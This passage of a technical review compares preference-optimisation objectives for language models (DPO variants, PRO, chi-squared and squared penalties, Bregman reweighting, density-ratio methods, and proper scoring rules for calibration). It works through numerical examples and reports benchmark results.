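|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

At $\beta=1$ the two terms have compatible optima. At $\beta=0.1$ an honest forecast requires odds of about 4,800 to 1, while log loss on the chosen responses is minimised at odds of 7 to 3. A strong SFT term therefore keeps the total high but badly distorts the forecast, and weakening it to protect the forecast also weakens the incentive to keep the total high.

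DPOP subtracts a penalty from the score gap only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference. At $\beta=1$, every policy with A and B in the ratio 7 to 3 and B's probability at 0.25 or above is optimal, so the total probability of A and B can lie anywhere from 0.83 to 1. At $\beta=0.1$, no policy can both match the honest forecast and avoid the penalty, because the honest forecast requires B to be very unlikely and annotators choose B in 30% of comparisons.

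ORPO drops the reference policy. It combines log loss on the chosen response with a pairwise term that compares odds, $P/(1-P)$, instead of probabilities. ORPO uses the average probability per token as $P$, so it relies mainly on the added log loss to keep chosen responses likely. If $P$ were the probability of the whole response, the pairwise term would depend slightly on the total probability of the two responses. For example, the gap in log-odds would be 1.12 when A and B have probabilities 0.35 and 0.15, and 0.89 when they have 0.07 and 0.03.

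The SFT term raises the likelihood of chosen responses, as the refusal experiment showed, but its effect on quality is less favourable. Kim and colleagues list AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mostly taken from earlier papers, in which DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%. The rates were lower for three methods that include a supervised term: 38.1% for ORPO, 34.1% for CPO and 33.9% for SLiC. These methods also differ from DPO in other ways, such as dropping the reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added term, though it agrees with the more controlled comparison by Im and colleagues.

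Huang and colleagues also showed theoretically that a version of the SFT term that averages $\log\pi$ over responses from the reference policy does not protect against wrong extrapolation unless the set of available policies is convex. In their earlier counterexample, for example, the data do not determine whether $a_1$ or $a_2$ is the good response. The reference gives both responses the same probability, and the two candidate policies are the same except that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are swapped, so the SFT term scores the policies equally.

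If the set of policies the model can represent were convex, it would also include the even mixture of the two policies. The SFT term would favour this mixture, because log loss heavily penalises the very low probability that each candidate gives to one of the two responses. At $\beta=0.2$, the mixture's average true reward is 0.49, compared with 0.22 for the wrong policy and 0.75 for the right one. Language models with a fixed architecture do not generally form a convex set, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

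### Treating all unseen responses as one

Proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), from Guo and colleagues, approximates the full regulariser by combining all unseen responses into a single "hyper response" $H$. Its probability is whatever the labelled responses leave over, which costs almost nothing to compute. For a pair A and B, its score is

$$r_H=\beta\log\frac{1-\pi(A)-\pi(B)}{1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}.$$

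The loss for one pair then has three parts:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+T(r_w-r_H)+T(r_l-r_H),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and

$$T(u)=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(u)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-u).$$

The first part is the DPO loss. The other two are log losses for imaginary comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the group. $T$ is lowest at $u=0$, where the probabilities of the labelled response and the group have changed by the same factor relative to the reference.

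In the four-response example, $H$ contains C and D, and its reference probability is 0.5. The table uses $\beta=1$ and compares the two policies that DPO could not distinguish.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A and B | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.07, 0.03 |
| Probability of the group | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| DPO part | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| A against the group | 0.707 | 1.075 |
| B against the group | 0.725 | 1.419 |
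| Total loss | 2.044 | 3.104 |

When probability moves from A and B to the group, the DPO part stays the same and both group terms rise. The loss now has one best probability for each labelled response, 0.322 for A and 0.187 for B, which leaves 0.491 for the group. The loss still doesn't determine how C and D split that 0.491.

The group terms also pull A and B towards each other. At the optimum the sigmoid forecast for A is 0.63 instead of 0.70. The preference probability is still recoverable from the gap $d$ between A and B, but through a different link,

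$$p=\sigma(d)+\sigma(d/2)-\tfrac12.$$

Under PRO, a pair whose only label favours A has a best gap of 1.51, which gives a forecast of 0.82. PRO therefore resolves underdetermination within the labelled pair and prevents infinite gaps, but it moves forecasts closer to one half.

The grouping matters less for real text than in this example. Two long responses have so little probability that the group's share is almost exactly 1 before and after training. Guo and colleagues checked this and set $r_H=0$ in all the experiments they report. The extra terms then penalise any increase or decrease in each labelled response's log-probability relative to the reference. Fixing the group total also gives little protection against bad unseen text, since a single nonsensical response could take nearly all of the group's probability without changing the total. The experiments therefore test whether anchoring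 the labelled responses helps, which limits displacement more directly than fixing the group total does.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-sft on UltraFeedback, and likelihoods changed as predicted. DPO first raised the scores of chosen responses and then steadily lowered them. Under PRO the scores stayed positive throughout, so chosen responses remained more likely than under the reference model.

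In a run with Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH at $\beta=0.1$, DPO's responses became much longer and its win rate fell, while PRO's response length and win rate stayed close to their first measured values. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, was told to favour concise answers, so the win rate partly depends on length.

KTO scores individual responses labelled good or bad and does not rely on the difference between two likelihoods. Its responses still grew from 113.6 to 235.6 tokens in the same experiment, so removing the pairwise comparison was not enough to control length. Guo and colleagues suggest that KTO's gradient fades when a good response has already become unlikely, so the loss cannot make it likely again.

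The next table shows the Mistral results. PRO-P used pairs, and PRO-B used the same responses with separate good and bad labels.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.7% | 4.87 | 2.4 | 51.5 |
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| KTO | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| PRO-P | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |
| PRO-B | 20.5% | 6.06 | 30.1 | 59.8 |

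PRO did best on the first three benchmarks and slightly worse than DPO on ARC, a test of science questions. Each result is the method's best over several values of $\beta$, which makes the comparison fairer than one at a single $\beta$ but somewhat overstates every method's performance.

Another experiment varied the strength of PRO's anchor separately from $\beta$, DPO's usual penalty strength. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in Anthropic-HH and trained PRO-B on the remaining data. The model produced repetitive, meaningless text and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Raising $\beta$ tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but raising $\alpha$, PRO's coefficient on the anchoring terms, from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% achieved with the full dataset.

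$\beta$ controls how quickly the anchor's pull reaches its maximum, while $\alpha$ controls the maximum, so a larger $\beta$ cannot stop the policy from drifting if the preference signal is strong enough. The test result is good evidence that the missing anchor matters, although Guo and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for the test and KTO has no equivalent setting.

### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference

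DPO's score is $\beta\log z$, where $z$ is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. This form follows from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, and a different penalty gives a different score. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which gives chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO) the score $\beta(z+\log z)$. They also clip the gap between two scores to a fixed range. Pipano and colleagues use the penalty function $\tfrac12(\log z)^2$, which gives their method, SquaredPO, the score $\beta(\log z)/z$.

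Both methods keep DPO's log loss on the gap, so without clipping they are strictly proper for the annotator's choice. Unlike DPO's gap, theirs changes when both responses become less likely by the same factor. That might seem to settle the total, but one pair still supplies only one equation for two probabilities. With $\beta=1$, each of the following policies gives the correct forecast of 0.70 in the four-response example:

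| Loss | A and B with a total of 0.5 | A and B with a total of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.350, 0.150 | 0.070, 0.030 |
| $\chi$PO | 0.303, 0.197 | 0.067, 0.033 |
| SquaredPO | 0.335, 0.165 | 0.052, 0.048 |

Neither change removes underdetermination. Pipano and colleagues accept a related limit. They prove that the location of a penalty's minimum matters for displacement, but describe their condition as necessary, not sufficient.

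The new scores can still reduce displacement by changing how far the probabilities must move. Suppose $\beta=0.01$ and the honest forecast is 0.7. DPO must widen the log-probability gap by 85 nats. Under $\chi$PO, raising the chosen response's log-probability by 4.4 nats is enough, because $z$ grows much faster than $\log z$. Under SquaredPO, the rejected response's log-probability need only fall by 3.3 nats. The same $\beta$ therefore restrains the policy much more strongly in the two new methods than in DPO.

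In the counterexample with two reward functions, this restraint limits the damage when the tie-break selects the wrong function. The table shows this case, using the same ten comparisons and $\beta=0.2$ as before.

| Response | Reference | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ (true reward 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| $a_1$ (true reward 1) | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| $a_2$ (true reward 0) | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
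| $a_3$ (true reward 0) | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

$\chi$PO raises the probability of $a_0$, the better response in the data, while DPO lowers it. If the tie-break selects the correct function instead, $\chi$PO's average reward is 0.50 and DPO's is 0.75. Caution about uncompared responses helps only when the extrapolation is wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that $\chi$PO can compete with any policy that the reference data cover well, a guarantee that DPO lacks.

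They then trained Pythia-1B on Reddit summaries and used GPT-4o to compare the results with a fixed baseline. The figures are averages over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods are indistinguishable at the standard setting of one epoch and $\beta=0.05$. $\chi$PO is much more tolerant of long training and small $\beta$, and it stays closer to the reference in KL divergence. But one would expect these results from a stronger restraint at the same $\beta$. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether the form of the penalty has a benefit of its own.

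Kim and colleagues tested a chi-squared loss on dialogue with Pythia-2.8B. The model trained with it beat the dataset's preferred responses 53.5% of the time, against 48.5% for DPO, but the entropy of its outputs was 15% lower. Chi-squared losses thus resisted overtraining on summaries but did not produce more varied text on dialogue.

Pipano and colleagues compared all three losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged each model against the starting model.

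| Epochs | SquaredPO | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the starting model at any point, so it scored about the same as a model that barely changed would. The three methods were nearly equal on general benchmarks after one epoch, with length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 between 29.2% and 29.6%.

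Displacement weakened under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still became less likely on average, but by less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Pipano and colleagues also tracked individual responses and found that, under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The difference also appeared with Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, where the figures were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO, though steady decline under DPO was much less common there.

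They explain this by treating SquaredPO as DPO with an adaptive $\beta$. When a chosen response becomes less likely, its effective $\beta$ rises, which should push it back towards the reference. This is only part of the mechanism, because the effective $\beta$ of an unlikely rejected response rises too. If the chosen response is at its reference probability and the rejected one has fallen to 4% of its reference probability, the downward push on the rejected log-probability is about 100 times as strong as the upward push on the chosen one.

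Early saturation may be more important. At $\beta=0.01$, SquaredPO reaches a score gap of 5, where the loss is nearly zero, once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 4.7 nats. DPO reaches the same score gap only after the log-probability gap has changed by 500 nats, so it keeps widening that gap for far longer. SquaredPO also stops raising the chosen response's probability once it is $e\approx2.7$ times the reference probability, and lowers it beyond that point.

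All these runs used $\beta=0.01$, a standard choice for DPO that was not tuned for SquaredPO. This might understate the quality SquaredPO can reach, but it also favours SquaredPO in the comparison of displacement. A DPO run at a larger $\beta$, matched to SquaredPO for distance from the reference, would show how much of the improvement comes from changing the model less. Pipano and colleagues trained with LoRA and acknowledge that they measured quality with only one model and one dataset.

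### Estimating ratios of probabilities

Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), the family from Kim and colleagues, is a useful control. Its members differ from DPO only in how they weight pairs, so they leave the total probability as unconstrained as DPO does.

Their preferred member, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), gives a pair with score gap $g$ the weight

$$\tfrac14\left(e^{-(\lambda+1)g}+e^{\lambda g}\right).$$

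At the start of training, when $g=0$, this equals DPO's weight of 0.5. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $g=2$ it is 0.69, while DPO's has dropped to 0.12. For positive $\lambda$, SBA concentrates on pairs the model already ranks confidently. If each pair has one label, the loss falls without limit as the gap grows, so SBA gives a stronger incentive for extreme gaps than DPO does.

This change improved the results, which would not be expected if free probability were the only cause of poor text. In the dialogue experiment, SBA beat the preferred responses 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and its outputs had 7.5% higher entropy. In summarisation with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 61.0% for SBA and 47.0% for DPO.

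On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Kim and colleagues applied BPO to SimPO's score instead of DPO's, so their 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2 should be compared with SimPO's 53.7%, a gain of 2.2 points. Results for Mistral-7B also improved, from 15.1% to 19.1% when BPO modified DPO and from 21.5% to 23.7% when it modified SimPO.

These gains show that reweighting pairs can improve text without determining absolute probabilities. Part of the advantage may come from tuning $\lambda$, which DPO lacks, and GPT-4 models judged all the comparisons. Kim and colleagues' comparisons do not show whether chosen responses became more or less likely, so it is unclear whether SBA improved quality despite greater displacement.

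Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO) changes the target itself. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, start from separate collections of preferred and unpreferred responses, with no pairing between them. They assume that the reference is a mixture of the two distributions,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=t\,p^{+}+(1-t)\,p^{-},$$

where $t$ is the share of responses labelled as preferred and is the same for every prompt. The aim is a policy equal to $p^+$. A policy $\pi$ then implies a ratio of unpreferred to preferred probability for each response,

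$$g_\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)-t}{1-t}.$$

In their implementation, log loss scores this ratio as a forecast of which collection a response came from. The forecast depends on the response's own probability, so a common factor no longer cancels.

Suppose annotators label A as preferred 70% of the time, B 30%, and C and D 50% each. With an even reference, $t=0.5$ and the preferred distribution is (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25). This is the first policy from the earlier example, and it is now the only optimum. Its loss is 1.304, compared with 2.358 for the second policy, (0.07, 0.03, 0.45, 0.45).

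This example includes labels for C and D. If annotators never labelled them, the theorem's assumption of unlimited data from both collections would fail, and DDRO would also depend on extrapolation.

DDRO is proper for the distribution of preferred responses, which SFT on the preferred collection would also recover with enough data. The unpreferred collection can improve the estimate but does not change the target. The target includes every response that annotators sometimes accept, so DDRO does not sharpen a 70% majority as DPO does at small $\beta$. No response can become more than $1/t$ times as likely as under the reference, which limits how far the policy can improve or drift.

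The practical loss adds a KL penalty to keep the model from forgetting earlier training. With a fixed penalty, the optimum is generally no longer the preferred distribution, so the consistency theorem applies only to the loss without the penalty. Higuchi and Suzuki report that DDRO matches or beats KTO and another unpaired method, BCO, on several benchmarks, and nearly matches or beats DPO when they split paired data into separate responses. These results support DDRO's usefulness but do not show that the model reached the preferred distribution.

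### Scoring text and correctness with proper rules

None of the changes so far makes the policy's probability a forecast that an answer is correct. Losses that score such a forecast directly can, but they are proper for correctness and don't measure which response annotators would prefer. A third target is the training text itself, which SFT already trains the model to forecast using log loss.

Shao and colleagues tried the token-level Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability of the observed token by the Euclidean length of the vector of all token probabilities. Both scores are strictly proper, so they have the same optimum as log loss.

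The rules differ in how strongly they correct mistakes. If a yes-or-no event happens after the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the model's logit has magnitude 0.99 under log loss and about 0.02 under the Brier loss $(1-q)^2$. A model trained with the Brier loss therefore adjusts much less after events it considered nearly impossible, so odd examples affect it less, but it also learns more slowly from real surprises.

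Shao and colleagues found a similar problem with label smoothing. In their example, one of 100 labels is certain, and smoothing spreads a tenth of the probability evenly over all the labels. A model that still gives the certain label all the probability has an infinite loss under the logarithmic score, a loss of 0.0099 under the Brier score, and only 0.0001 under the spherical score. All three smoothed scores are strictly proper, but the spherical score gives almost no practical incentive to follow the smoothing. Shao and colleagues added a logarithmic penalty for labels whose probability was too low.

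They tested the rules on translation and summarisation, and on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters tuned on 52,000 instructions. They report that changing the loss, without adjusting other settings, substantially improved the generated text. These results are evidence that log loss is not always the best training loss for text, but they do not show that the alternatives make answers better calibrated, because the tests measured the quality of translations, summaries and open-ended answers.

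Reinforcement learning can score correctness through the confidence that a model states. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A combined reward is

$$c-w(s-c)^2,$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the Brier term. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the best report is $s=p$ for any positive $w$, and the expected reward is then

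$$p-w\,p(1-p).$$

With $w=1$ this equals $p^2$. It rises with $p$, so the model has an incentive both to give the answer most likely to be correct and to report that likelihood honestly. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20.

A scoring rule that is proper for confidence can still distort the choice of answer when added to a reward for correctness, depending on the rule and its weight. With the Brier term at $w=2$, an answer with a 20% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.12, even when its confidence is reported honestly. An answer that is certainly wrong, reported with zero confidence, receives 0, so the model would do better by giving the wrong answer on purpose. The Brier term never creates this incentive when $w$ is at most 1. An unweighted log score would create it, because the average reward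 for the 20% answer would be −0.30.

In the competition mathematics experiments described earlier, adding a Brier score to the reward improved calibration but lowered accuracy. When $w$ is at most 1, the formula does not imply such a trade-off at the optimum, so the loss of accuracy probably came from training. For instance, updates meant to correct the stated confidence may also have changed the reasoning that led to the answer.

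Long answers often contain many claims and no single confidence to score. Linguistic calibration instead scores a reader's forecasts. A person or another model uses the model's text to answer related questions with probabilities, and a proper rule scores those probabilities against the correct answers. This rewards the model for wording that leads the reader to accurate forecasts. Honest wording therefore depends on the reader. If readers take "probably" to mean 90%, a writer who is 70% sure should use a weaker word.

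A Brier loss on preferences has a different target from a Brier loss on correctness. Suppose 70% of annotators pick a confident answer that is wrong. An accurate model would give that answer a 0.7 chance of winning the comparison and a low chance of being correct, but training on the annotators' choices teaches only the first forecast.

### Remedies by symptom

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. A dash means that the experiments described here did not test that cell. None of these experiments checked whether a remedy preserved the accuracy of the pairwise forecasts, so the second half of the opening prediction remains untested.

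| Change to the objective | Falling likelihood of chosen responses | Growing length | Quality of text or answers | Calibration of answers or stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on chosen responses, added to DPO | reversed | — | mixed, often below DPO | — |
| DPOP | — | — | below DPO on AlpacaEval 2, mixed on IFEval | — |
| PRO | prevented | prevented in one set-up | equal to or above DPO on most benchmarks | — |
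| $\chi$PO | — | — | similar to DPO at standard settings, better after long training | — |
| SquaredPO | reduced | — | similar to DPO after one epoch, better after long training | — |
| BPO with SBA weighting | — | — | above DPO | — |
| DDRO | — | — | close to or above DPO | — |
| Brier or spherical loss on each token | — | — | above log loss | — |
| Brier term on stated confidence | — | — | lower accuracy in one test | improved |
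| Log loss on labelled answers after DPO (calibration-aware fine-tuning) | — | — | little change in preference quality, slightly higher accuracy | improved |
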